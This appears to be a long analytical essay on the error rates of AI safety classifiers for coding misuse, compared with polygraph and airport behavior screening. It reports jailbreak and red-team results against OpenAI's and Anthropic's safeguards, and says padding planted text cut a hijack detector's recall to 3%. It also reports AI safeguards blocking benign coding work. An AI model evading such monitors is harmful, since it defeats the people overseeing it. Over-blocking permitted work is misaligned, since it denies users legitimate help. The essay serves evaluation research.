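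Repositories are also limited as evidence. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers that connect language models to outside tools, looking for security weaknesses with one set of 31 text patterns. He then checked 42 findings of each of seven kinds by hand. Precision was 93% for software components without a fixed version and 79% for code that passes a caller's access token on to another service. In both cases, the evidence is mostly in the matched line. Precision was only 24% for overly broad permissions, where a finding's accuracy depends on whether the program enforces them, and 17% for command injection, where it depends on whether outside text ever reaches a command line.

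Kraishan was the only rater, and he counted undecidable cases as false positives, which lowers the low figures somewhat. He was also looking for weaknesses, which are often accidental, rather than bad intent. So the census illustrates how precision falls when the answer depends on later use, but it does not demonstrate the ceiling. A scanner that traced data through the whole program could probably do much better on command injection, but tracing an exploit's code will not reveal whether a client agreed to a test. A repository could include a signed agreement, but an attacker could forge one.

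Attackers can also divide their work so that no single session reveals its harmful purpose. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole, so it assesses cyber risk at the level of an operation or campaign. Every request in such a campaign could be correctly classed as low-risk even though an attacker sent it.

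### Disagreement over labels

To measure precision, someone has to decide which flagged requests are truly malicious. In most public test collections, prompts are labelled malicious because their makers wrote them to be. Language models generated the 12,662 cybersecurity prompts in CySecBench, and other models then classified and rephrased them. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that CySecBench's makers reported no statistic for agreement between raters. No attacker or tester sent these prompts during real work, so there is no actual intent to check the labels against.

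Another collection, Scam2Prompt, has 1,377 innocent-looking developer requests that lead models to put links to scam sites in the code they write. An ordinary developer could send any of these requests in good faith and would be the one at risk from the harmful output.

Young and Moody measured agreement on a simpler question, whether a prompt asks for working code or for an explanation. Five language models from different companies each classified 6,675 prompts from eight collections of malicious requests. All five agreed on 76.9% of the prompts, and at least four agreed on 95%. Their kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. Among the collections with a real mix of both kinds of prompt, kappa was lowest for CySecBench, at 0.66. An earlier panel of five other models had labelled 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels'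 majority labels matched on 94% of them.

Those figures are respectable, and the match between panels suggests that the distinction doesn't depend on the choice of judges. But whether a prompt asks for code is usually plain from its wording. Agreement about intent is likely to be lower, and Young and Moody did not measure it. Their judges were also models, whose labels can match one another without matching people's. They cite a study in which GPT-4's safety ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.59.

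Human experts disagree about categories too. OpenAI concedes that they may label edge cases differently even with a shared taxonomy, and that training reduces this problem without removing it. The company had testers spend 2,151 hours looking for violations that its monitor had failed to block. They submitted 279 reports, of which OpenAI counted only the 132 that expert labellers agreed on. Some of the others may have failed for different reasons, but it seems that even people hired to find violations of a policy often misjudge its limits. Such disagreement also limits any classifier's measured accuracy. If two experts agree on 90% of borderline cases, a classifier that perfectly reproduced one expert's judgments would score 90% against the other's.

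Rare misuse makes agreement hard to interpret. In four of the eight collections, nearly every prompt asked for code, and kappa was near zero even though the judges almost always agreed. In MalwareBench, for example, average agreement was 98.9% and kappa was −0.006. When nearly everything belongs in one category, raters would agree nearly all the time by chance, which leaves almost no agreement beyond chance for kappa to measure.

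A random sample of coding traffic would have the same problem. Suppose two reviewers label the example month's requests for malice, each with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on 99.8% of requests, but kappa would be about 0.06, and each reviewer would confirm only 6% of the other's flags.

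## How accurate coding-misuse classifiers are

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, has some of the most detailed published figures on how well misuse classifiers apply their provider's rules. It covers both the fast topic model and the slower monitor:

| Model | What it has to detect | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast topic model | Anything about cybersecurity | Samples resembling live traffic, with synthetic labels | Over 90% | Not given |
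| Slower monitor, on user prompts | High-risk dual use or harmful actions | Deliberately hard examples, labelled by experts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Slower monitor, on the assistant's responses | High-risk dual use or harmful actions | Deliberately hard examples, labelled by experts | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The 90% in the first row is a target: OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least that share of cybersecurity material. A model that flagged everything would also meet the target, so the figure means little without a false positive rate.

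The slower monitor's test was much harder. Some examples were jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and others were borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. On this set, about five in eight flagged prompts and three in four flagged responses did not belong to a restricted category. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible. It also lists limited precision among the system's remaining risks, because false alarms create more reviews and can delay finding real attackers.

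### From a test set to live traffic

Neither precision figure would hold in live traffic, where violations are much rarer than in the test. The false positive rate is more portable, and although OpenAI does not give one, it follows from the other numbers. Rearranging the odds form of Bayes' rule gives:

false positive rate = recall × test-set odds × (1 − precision) / precision

The test-set odds are the number of violations in the test divided by the number of other examples. OpenAI does not give these either, so the result depends on an assumption:

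| Assumed share of violations in the test | False positive rate, prompts | False positive rate, responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 33.0% | 69.9% |

The share can't be much higher than this. If violations made up more than 43% of the prompts or 26% of the responses, the false positive rate would exceed 100%.

The higher precision for prompts in the table does not show that the monitor judges prompts better than responses. If 10% of the test prompts and 5% of the test responses were violations, the false positive rate would be 14.7% for both, and the difference in precision would come entirely from the larger share of violations among the prompts.

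In the example month, a false positive rate of 14.7% would produce about 14.7 million false flags and 7,780 true ones, for a precision of 0.05%. That estimate is far too low, because OpenAI picked test examples that were hard to classify. Most requests to a coding assistant are about things like page layouts and failing tests, and few come near the boundary of a cybersecurity policy. Requests reach the slower monitor only if the topic model passes them on.

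The false positive rate for all traffic is an average over easy and hard requests. Suppose that one benign request in 1,000 is as borderline as OpenAI's test prompts, and that the monitor wrongly flags 15% of those but only one in 10,000 of the rest. The overall false positive rate is then 0.025%, and precision in the example month is 24%. If one benign request in 100 is borderline, the overall rate is 0.16% and precision is 4.6%. These inputs are invented, but a provider needs to know how much of its traffic is borderline before it can use a result from a hard test set.

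In OpenAI's test, a flag on a penetration tester's restricted request counts as a success, even though the tester isn't malicious. The false positive rate for malice is therefore higher than the rate for restricted categories, by an amount that depends on how many penetration testers use the product.

OpenAI's later announcements mix these two questions. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those for earlier models. Better detection alone is unlikely to explain this, because a monitor that already catches 78% of violations could increase the number it catches by at most 29%. Most of the increase probably came from blocking activity that OpenAI used to allow. With GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, logged-in users could do high-risk dual-use work by default, subject to monitoring.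 OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards can inconvenience benign users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Recall against people who evade

The hard positives in OpenAI's test probably make recall look too low for careless attackers. For skilled ones it may be too high.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it tested the model on a set of offensive cyber tasks, making no attempt to evade the classifiers and setting the model to stop when blocked. The classifiers kept it from making progress on any of the tasks. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, some using one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests) in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief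 early test.

OpenAI's monitor did worse against people paid to beat it. Testers worked for 1,375 hours and submitted 21 candidate universal jailbreaks. Six of these worked on all six prompts OpenAI supplied, and another 14 worked on at least four. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none. The UK institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

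That last result shows that a classifier's recall per request can differ from its success against a persistent attacker. If all the requests had been equally difficult, the attacker would have needed to succeed on only about 0.75% of attempts to produce it, so safeguards that stop more than 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. The failed attempts are flagged, but the flags help only if someone reviews them together.

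A recall figure for a known jailbreak is less informative. After Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier on examples of their technique, and it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker would presumably try a different one.

### The safety margin

In that episode, the researchers got Fable 5 to perform a task that Anthropic did not consider very dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and every model tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Fable 5 was still supposed to block the task because it fell within the safety margin.

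On a scale from plainly harmful to plainly harmless, Anthropic sets the cutoff well past the ambiguous requests. This margin means that a request has to look "very clearly safe" to pass. It catches more harmful requests and also makes jailbreaks less useful. A jailbreak disguises a request to make it look safer to the classifier, and a small disguise may get someone into the margin without getting them anything that would help much in an attack.

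A margin can sharply reduce precision. Suppose that without one, the classifier in the example month would catch 7,000 malicious requests and wrongly flag about 20,000 benign ones, for a precision of 26%. If the margin adds another 1,000 malicious requests and 80,000 benign ones, precision falls to 7.4%, as in the first section, because only one in 81 of the added flags is correct. Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra 1,000 malicious requests would do and what happens to the people who sent the 80,000 benign ones.

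Anthropic can change the size of the margin, so its false positive rate partly reflects a policy decision. It could remove some false alarms immediately by accepting more risk, but it would have to train a better classifier to fix the others. A count of blocks does not distinguish between the two kinds. Anthropic regards only blocks on benign work, such as ordinary debugging or secure coding, as likely false positives.

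Anthropic went further in biology and chemistry, sending most requests in those fields to a weaker model at launch. It later wrote that it had expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Its overall block rate for Fable 5 therefore includes many requests for which it barely tried to separate harmful from harmless.

### How often Fable falls back

Anthropic's launch and safeguards posts give no recall or precision for its cyber classifiers on ordinary traffic. Their only figure from real use is that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger a fallback. That figure covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. The Hacker News (2026) points out that it also includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that the safeguards disrupted by mistake.

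Nearly all sessions are benign, so the combined per-session false positive rate for the three topics can't have been much above 5%. If one session in 1,000 were malicious, a 5% flag rate with 80% recall would give a precision of 1.6%, just below the 2% ceiling calculated in the first section.

The safeguards probably flagged far fewer than 5% of individual prompts. The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected averaged about 13 prompts. If Fable sessions were about as long, and each flagged session contained only one flagged prompt, the safeguards would have flagged about 0.4% of prompts. The figure would be higher if some sessions contained several flagged prompts, and lower if sessions were longer. A classifier that is rarely wrong about a single prompt could therefore still flag 5% of sessions, because each session contains many prompts.

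Anthropic has since changed the safeguards several times. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred dual-use work such as virology. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) also says the update "should" have this effect. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gave figures for Fable 5.2 in November.

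| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, all topics | No comparison |
| July | New cyber classifier | More blocks on benign coding and debugging, by an unstated amount | Fable 5 at launch |
| August | Narrower biology safeguards | About 85% fewer biology blocks | Fable 5 before the update |
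| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users; 85% fewer on medical or biology questions | Apparently Fable 5, at an unstated date |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks; 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology | Fable 5.1, in early testing |

Fable 5.2 very likely blocks fewer coding requests than Fable 5 did in July, but it is unclear how many fewer. Applying two successive cuts of 60% to the 5% gives 0.8%, but this is not a reliable estimate. The 5% covers all topics and dates from before the July classifier, which increased the number of cyber blocks. The September cut applies to some users, and it counts interventions instead of sessions with at least one intervention. A session that goes from five interventions to two has 60% fewer but still counts as a flagged session. The 85% for biology in September could even be the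 August cut reported a second time.

The November figures share a baseline, so they allow a rough estimate of how many of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Blocks fell by 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for biology and 55% overall. If nearly all blocks concerned one of those two subjects, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. The figures are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about two thirds to 85%. That would make cybersecurity the main source of blocks by then, at least among the users of Claude's apps and coding agent who were included in the test.

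Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If this means that Fable 5.2 still blocks every dangerous request that Fable 5.1 would have blocked, then the 60% of cyber blocks that disappeared were all unnecessary, and Fable 5.1's precision on cyber requests was at most 40%, even by Anthropic's own standard for what is worth blocking. It may have been lower, since many of the remaining blocks may be false too. If the new safeguards do let more dangerous requests through, some of the blocks that disappeared were correct and the ceiling would be higher than 40%. Pogorelec gives no recall figures that would show which is the case.

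### Different work, different error rates

An average over all sessions hides large differences between users. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, collected early complaints that Fable 5 blocked innocuous requests, and quoted one researcher who said that even a request to write secure code set off the safeguards. Complaints do not give a rate, but independent tests do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows that the share of test tasks on which Fable 5 fell back to another model varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench. Someone whose daily work resembled that benchmark would see fallbacks far more often than the 5% average.

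Anthropic's own results support this. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), notes that the company listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, in one table of benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Fable scored 5.1 points lower. The cyber safeguards accounted for the gap even though, as paddo describes them, the tasks had no cyber content. Each blocked attempt can reduce the number of successes by at most one. So if the safeguards explain the whole gap, they must have interfered with at least 5% of attempts, and probably more, since the fallback model would have completed some of the tasks anyway. Terminal-Bench tasks are hard and involve many commands, so this figure can't be applied to routine coding, but it suggests that the false positive rate rises on the long agentic jobs for which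 people choose the strongest models.

A related field has better data on how error rates move. Abbasi and colleagues compared the detector of hijacked AI agents described in the first section, which is in the first row below, with several others on the same collection of synthetic agent sessions:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
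| Logistic regression on which tools the agent used and how | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Language-model monitor running on Llama 3.3 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| The same monitor running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The classifier in the last row wrongly flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but Abbasi and colleagues found that it had learned the templates used to generate the data. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. When they ran the classifier on recorded sessions from a different benchmark, it ranked attacks no better than chance, and at its original threshold it flagged nothing. A coding-misuse classifier trained on synthetic attack prompts could have the same weakness, and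 a test set from the same generator would not reveal it.

Even if the finding of no false positives in 825 sessions is taken at face value, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, a classifier with that rate and 76% recall would have a precision of 16%.

The language-model monitor, which had no training on either benchmark, transferred much better, but its error rates varied a great deal between datasets. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless synthetic sessions but only 3.8% of the harmless recorded ones. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 5.4% on the synthetic set and 32% on the recorded set. Many of the synthetic sessions were designed to look suspicious, which may explain part of the difference.

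Thresholds also became less reliable when agents used tools that weren't in the detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of the agents' tools. When they hid all the names, the logistic regression's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Coding agents constantly acquire new tools, so a provider's false positive rate may be quite different a few months after it was measured.

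Recall was just as fragile. The same detector's recall fell from 77% to 3% when the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that an attacker plants. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have worked on an agent, but the detector had relied heavily on the length of text that the attacker controls, and its standard test scores did not reveal this.

These detectors look for agents hijacked by outsiders' instructions, while misuse classifiers look for users with malicious intent. The detectors' numbers therefore do not apply to misuse classifiers, though misuse classifiers' error rates could shift in the same ways.

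### Attainable precision

The best way to find a classifier's false positive rate on live traffic is to run it on that traffic. When misuse is rare, the flag rate is only slightly higher than the false positive rate (0.108% versus 0.1% in the example month), so it gives the provider a close upper limit without any labelling.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers chiefly target help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples written to fit a list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that one version increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version in 2026. Both results show that a classifier can screen real traffic for a narrow kind of danger while disrupting few users. Cybersecurity is a harder case for a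 coding assistant because many more programmers handle passwords, network scans and crash reports than ask about nerve agents.

Checking rates much lower than this takes many labelled examples. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one benign request in 10,000, a provider would have to run it on about 30,000 requests known to be benign without it flagging any. Automated labels are cheaper but less reliable. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays real ChatGPT conversations with it and has software label the answers. From this it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. OpenAI warns that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. If the software wrongly marked one harmless turn in 10,000, it would add about 10 false violations per 100,000 turns, which is more than the forecast total.

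The table below gives the precision of a classifier with 80% recall, counting a flag as correct only if the user is malicious. Perfect recall would raise each figure by at most a quarter of its value. A cell is bold if live traffic from a product that includes coding at least roughly supports its false positive rate, and its prevalence falls within the range estimated earlier for all traffic.

| False positive rate | 1 in 100 malicious | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Basis for the rate |
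|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | OpenAI's hard prompts, if 10% were violations |
| 5% | 14% | **1.6%** | **0.16%** | **0.02%** | Upper limit for Fable 5 at launch, per session |
| 0.4% | 67% | **17%** | **2.0%** | **0.2%** | Rough estimate for Fable 5 at launch, per prompt |
| 0.1% | 89% | 44% | 7.4% | 0.8% | Assumed in the example month |
| 0.05% | 94% | 62% | 14% | 1.6% | Constitutional classifiers, for other dangers |
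| 0.01% | 99% | 89% | 44% | 7.4% | No published measurement for cyber misuse |

For the 5% row, prevalence means the share of malicious sessions, and for the 0.4% row the share of malicious prompts.

The values in bold range from 0.02% to 17%. Anthropic's later cuts have probably moved Fable further down the table. If its cyber classifiers now do as well as the constitutional ones, most flags would be correct if one request in 1,000 were malicious, but only about one flag in seven would be correct if one request in 10,000 were.

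The first column, which assumes that one request in 100 is malicious, is the most misleading. That share might well be right within security work, but the low false positive rates further down the table come from general traffic. The false positive rate for hard prompts may be closer to the rate for security professionals, and at that rate 95% of flags would be false even if one request in 100 came from an attacker.

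## Polygraph screening and the choice of threshold

US agencies that handle secrets face a similar problem when they screen their own staff for spies. Very few employees are spies, and a polygraph gives only weak evidence of which ones are. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the research and works out what happens when an agency tests everyone.

### Suspects and employees

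A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance. Before the test, the examiner goes over the questions with the examinee, which takes from 30 minutes to two hours or longer. The examiner may also demonstrate that the machine can catch a lie, sometimes by trickery. The examinee then answers yes-or-no questions during the recording. In one common format, some questions concern the matter under investigation, while others would make almost anyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever violated a minor traffic law?" In theory, liars react more strongly to the first kind and truthful people to the second. If the chart suggests deception, the examiner asks about it and may repeat the test.

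None of the reactions a polygraph measures is unique to lying. An honest person who fears a false accusation can react the same way, so the committee expected only modest gains from better technique.

Police questioning a suspect can ask about a particular event, and both sides know what a truthful answer would be. An agency screening its employees has no such event, so its examiners ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever given classified information to an unauthorized person. One employee may react because he remembers once failing to wrap a report properly, while another with the same lapse may not think of it.

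Agencies were also unclear about what they were looking for. Among the first 2,000 people the Department of Energy screened, 85 had suspicious charts and were cleared after they admitted minor infractions. Officials told the committee that the program was meant to find serious breaches, so all 85 would be false positives unless some were hiding something worse. Some of the department's staff counted them as successes because each person had something to admit. But the committee heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule, so equally tough interviews with 85 people who had passed might have produced as many admissions.

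### The evidence on accuracy

The committee based its estimates on 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data (3,099 examinations) and 0.89 across seven field studies. At a false positive rate of about 10%, recall ranged from 43% to 100% across individual results.

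The National Research Council committee thought even these medians overstated accuracy in real investigations. Volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose, and in field studies the examiner may already know the evidence against the suspect. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that US science agencies usually require for funding.

Evidence on screening was weaker still. In one simulation of the Energy Department's test, the area under the ROC curve was 0.90, with a recall of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 22%. But when truthful volunteers failed, examiners could look for an innocent explanation and remove them from the study, which made the false positive rate look lower than it was. The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The area was 0.81, and the study did not meet the committee's minimum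 standards.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

For its best-known example, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an area of 0.90, which is better than it expected from real screening. It counted the results at three thresholds. The rates below follow from its counts:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | False positive rate | Precision | All verdicts that are correct |
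|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 16% | 0.5% | 84% |
| Set to catch 50% | 5 | 340 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 97% |
| Set to catch 20% | 2 | 39 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 99.5% |

The counts are consistent with the bell-shaped distributions of scores that the committee assumed, apart from small rounding differences. (An endnote gives 1,664 loyal employees instead of 1,598 for the first row.)

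Every row describes the same test, with the same questions, machine and examiners, so the area under the curve is 0.90 throughout. Each examinee gets a score, and spies tend to score higher than loyal employees, but the two groups overlap. The agency chooses the cutoff, which is the score that counts as failing. The committee called a low cutoff "suspicious" and a high one "friendly". Lowering the cutoff fails more spies and more loyal employees, and raising it passes more of both.

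Moving from the most lenient threshold to the strictest catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees. The number of false alarms per additional spy also rises, from about 20 for each of the first two spies caught to about 100 for each of the next three and about 420 for each of the last three. The best threshold depends on how common spies are and how much harm each kind of error does.

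A stricter threshold increases precision tenfold here, but 95% of those who fail are still loyal. Under the same assumptions, the threshold would have to be so strict that the test caught only about one spy in 250 before half of those who failed were spies. That figure is rough because the assumed distributions are least trustworthy at such extremes. With a less accurate test, catching eight of the ten spies would mean failing more loyal employees, about 3,600 if the area under the ROC curve were 0.80 and about 5,100 if it were 0.70.

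The same test looks excellent when used on criminal suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, 4,800 people fail at the suspicious threshold, and 4,000 of them are guilty, for a precision of 83%. At the friendly threshold, precision is 98%. An examiner with years of police work could therefore have good reason to trust failed tests, but be badly wrong to do so when screening employees.

Thresholds can also shift without anyone deciding to move them. In one experiment that the National Research Council committee cites, six experienced interpreters used the same 30 charts from a mock crime to rate how likely each person was to be guilty. With the same cutoff on the rating scale, the share of innocent people who would have failed ranged from 27% to 76%, depending on the interpreter. Examiners also told the committee that they could influence people's physical reactions, which would have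 a similar effect.

### What a low failure rate implies

Real agencies failed far less than 16% of their staff. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 examinations, about 3%, produced suspicious reactions or significant information. The FBI tested about 700 of its people after learning that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, had spied for Moscow. Its director said that fewer than 1% had results that the bureau could not resolve.

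These low rates imply low recall. Because spies are so rare, the failure rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. For any assumed ROC curve, the false positive rate determines how many spies the test catches. The National Research Council committee calculated recall in this way:

| Share of examinees who fail | Recall if the area is 0.90 | If 0.80 | If 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as at the Defense Department | 48% | 25% | 14% |
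| 1%, as at the FBI | 30% | 13% | 7% |

The agencies had avoided accusing many loyal people by accepting a test that would miss most spies. If Hanssen had taken three independent tests at the FBI's failure rate, he would have had about a 34% chance of failing at least one, assuming an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. Even failing would not have exposed him, because many innocent people would have failed too.

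Passing such a test is only weak evidence that someone is not a spy. At the Defense Department's failure rate and an area of 0.80, a pass lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,300. Yet the committee found that many security officials believed people who passed were "cleared", and it worried that this belief would lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

### Deterrence, admissions and follow-up

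Defenders of polygraph screening can accept this arithmetic, because much of their case does not depend on the test catching spies. They argue first that the test deters spies. The committee heard that Soviet handlers had told John Walker, a US naval officer, to refuse any promotion that required a polygraph. If the story is true, the test kept him out of some posts but did not stop him from spying. The committee found no direct research on deterrence by polygraph, but it thought some effect was likely, partly because frequent random drug tests in the US armed forces had been associated with lower drug use.

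Polygraph screening deters people only if they believe that they may be caught and that the consequences will be serious. It could do this even with an imprecise test and a friendly threshold, although the effect would shrink if everyone knew that nobody failed. Screening also deters honest people, who may avoid or leave jobs where a false alarm could ruin their careers. In 1999, a panel of senior scientists at Sandia National Laboratories thought polygraph testing by the Energy Department would probably make the country less secure, according to a quotation in a document list kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

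Admissions are a stronger argument for polygraph screening. The Defense Department reported that during polygraph examinations, people had revealed significant information that earlier interviews and investigations had missed. In most cases it came out in conversation with the examiner. But a fake machine can also produce admissions. In one experiment, researchers gave students secret advance information about a test and later asked whether they had received any. Of 20 students connected to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted it, compared with one of 20 questioned without the machine. Tom McCuin, a retired Army Reserve officer who defended polygraphs for catching leakers, cited a friend in intelligence who thinks the machine is often "little more than a prop". Admissions may be a reason to keep using the polygraph, but they aren't evidence that its readings are accurate.

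Finally, agencies say they treat the result as one piece of evidence among several. The Energy Department's rules barred it from punishing anyone solely because of a failed test. The committee agreed that a failed test should only trigger an investigation, but it found no follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph. An agency would therefore have to investigate all 1,606 people who failed in the committee's example by slow conventional means. Such investigations can do harm even when they end without an accusation. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers were in effect suspended, some for years.

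The committee also could not find out how agencies combined the polygraph with other evidence. The Energy Department first described its manual on the subject as confidential and later said it was still being written. The committee concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, even though it might help with deterrence and with eliciting admissions.

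### Polygraph policy since the review

In 1999, before the review, the Energy Department proposed expanding testing from 800 people to 3,000, and Congress then raised the number to 13,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2007). After the review, Congress told the department to revise the program in light of the review's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the program to ending polygraph screening.

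Intelligence agencies kept using the polygraph. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence from 2010 to 2017, expanded its use to "help detect and deter potential leakers", according to POGO's *Intelligence chief uses unreliable lie detector technology to plug media leaks*. His later directive on polygraph vetting made no major change to existing policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks*.

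Polygraph use has grown again since 2025. Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) reports that the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were also using the tests for this purpose. In October 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) published a report on a draft Pentagon plan for random polygraph tests in offices with more than 5,000 staff. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, over leaks about the Iran war, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026).

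The scientific case for polygraph screening has not improved since the 2003 review. A former CIA officer, writing in Defense One (2025), says that a 2004 review by the American Psychological Association and assessments published in 2019 reached the same skeptical conclusion.

The Joint Staff tests were more defensible than random screening because investigators asked about particular leaks and tested only 50 people. Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026) puts the whole staff at 1,500 to 2,000. If one of the 50 was a leaker, and the test had the 80% recall and 16% false positive rate of the committee's first threshold, about eight innocent people would fail and precision would be about 9%. If investigators had tested 2,000 people for the same leaker, about 320 innocent people would have failed and precision would have been 0.25%. Narrowing the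 group helps only if the leaker is in it, and even then most people who failed would be innocent.

### Polygraphs and coding classifiers

Polygraphs and coding classifiers both look for a hidden intention that is very rare in the population they screen, and a threshold works the same way in both. The polygraph's error rates can't be applied to a coding classifier, though, because the classifier reads what someone is asking for instead of measuring sweat. Anthropic's safety margin is a suspicious threshold in the committee's sense. When a provider announces fewer blocks, it may have built a better classifier or chosen a friendlier threshold, and telling which requires figures for both recall and false positives. The Energy Department's 85 disputed cases also resemble a flag on an honest penetration tester, whose request does belong to the flagged category but who has no malicious intent.

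The deterrent effect of polygraph screening carries over less well to screening coding requests. A polygraph examinee is a named employee with a career to lose, while a banned attacker may open another account. Attackers also learn immediately when a request is visibly blocked, and can keep rewording it until it passes. They would be less certain whether they had been detected if the provider logged flags without telling them. A provider that claims either kind of flag has some deterrent effect would need evidence from attackers' behavior, because a count of flags doesn't measure deterrence.

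The benefit of admissions hardly carries over to screening coding requests, because the provider does not interview its users. Even a 30-minute conversation about each of the 107,990 flags in the example month would take about 54,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work for one person. A coding classifier can, however, do some good without identifying anyone. Blocking a request for a working exploit withholds the exploit from whoever asked for it, whereas a failed polygraph does not by itself stop a spy from copying documents.

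## Airport screening for hostile intent

Airports screen far more people than any polygraph program does. Officers use X-ray machines and metal detectors to look for objects such as guns, knives and explosives. They also use behavior detection, which the United States began testing at airports in 2003, to look for people who intend harm.

An officer who sees what looks like a knife on the X-ray can open the bag and check. If the knife is there, the alarm was correct, and removing it makes the flight safer whatever its owner was planning. No such check can settle whether a nervous passenger is a terrorist or is just afraid of flying. Using a classifier to withhold exploits is like screening bags for knives, but a provider that tries to identify which of its users are attackers has to judge intent, as behavior officers do, which is much harder.

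### How SPOT worked

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, called its program Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. By 2012 it had about 3,000 behavior officers at 176 airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed SPOT several times. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) describes three steps:

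1. Two officers watch passengers in line and chat with some of them. They add up points for signs of stress, fear or deception that depart from what is normal at that checkpoint. According to TSA, this takes less than 30 seconds for an average passenger.
2. If the points pass a threshold, the officers refer the passenger to secondary screening. They ask casual questions, check travel documents and search the passenger and any bags, which takes about 13 minutes.
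3. If the points pass a higher threshold, or the officers find something like a forged document, they call the police, who may question, release, detain or arrest the passenger.

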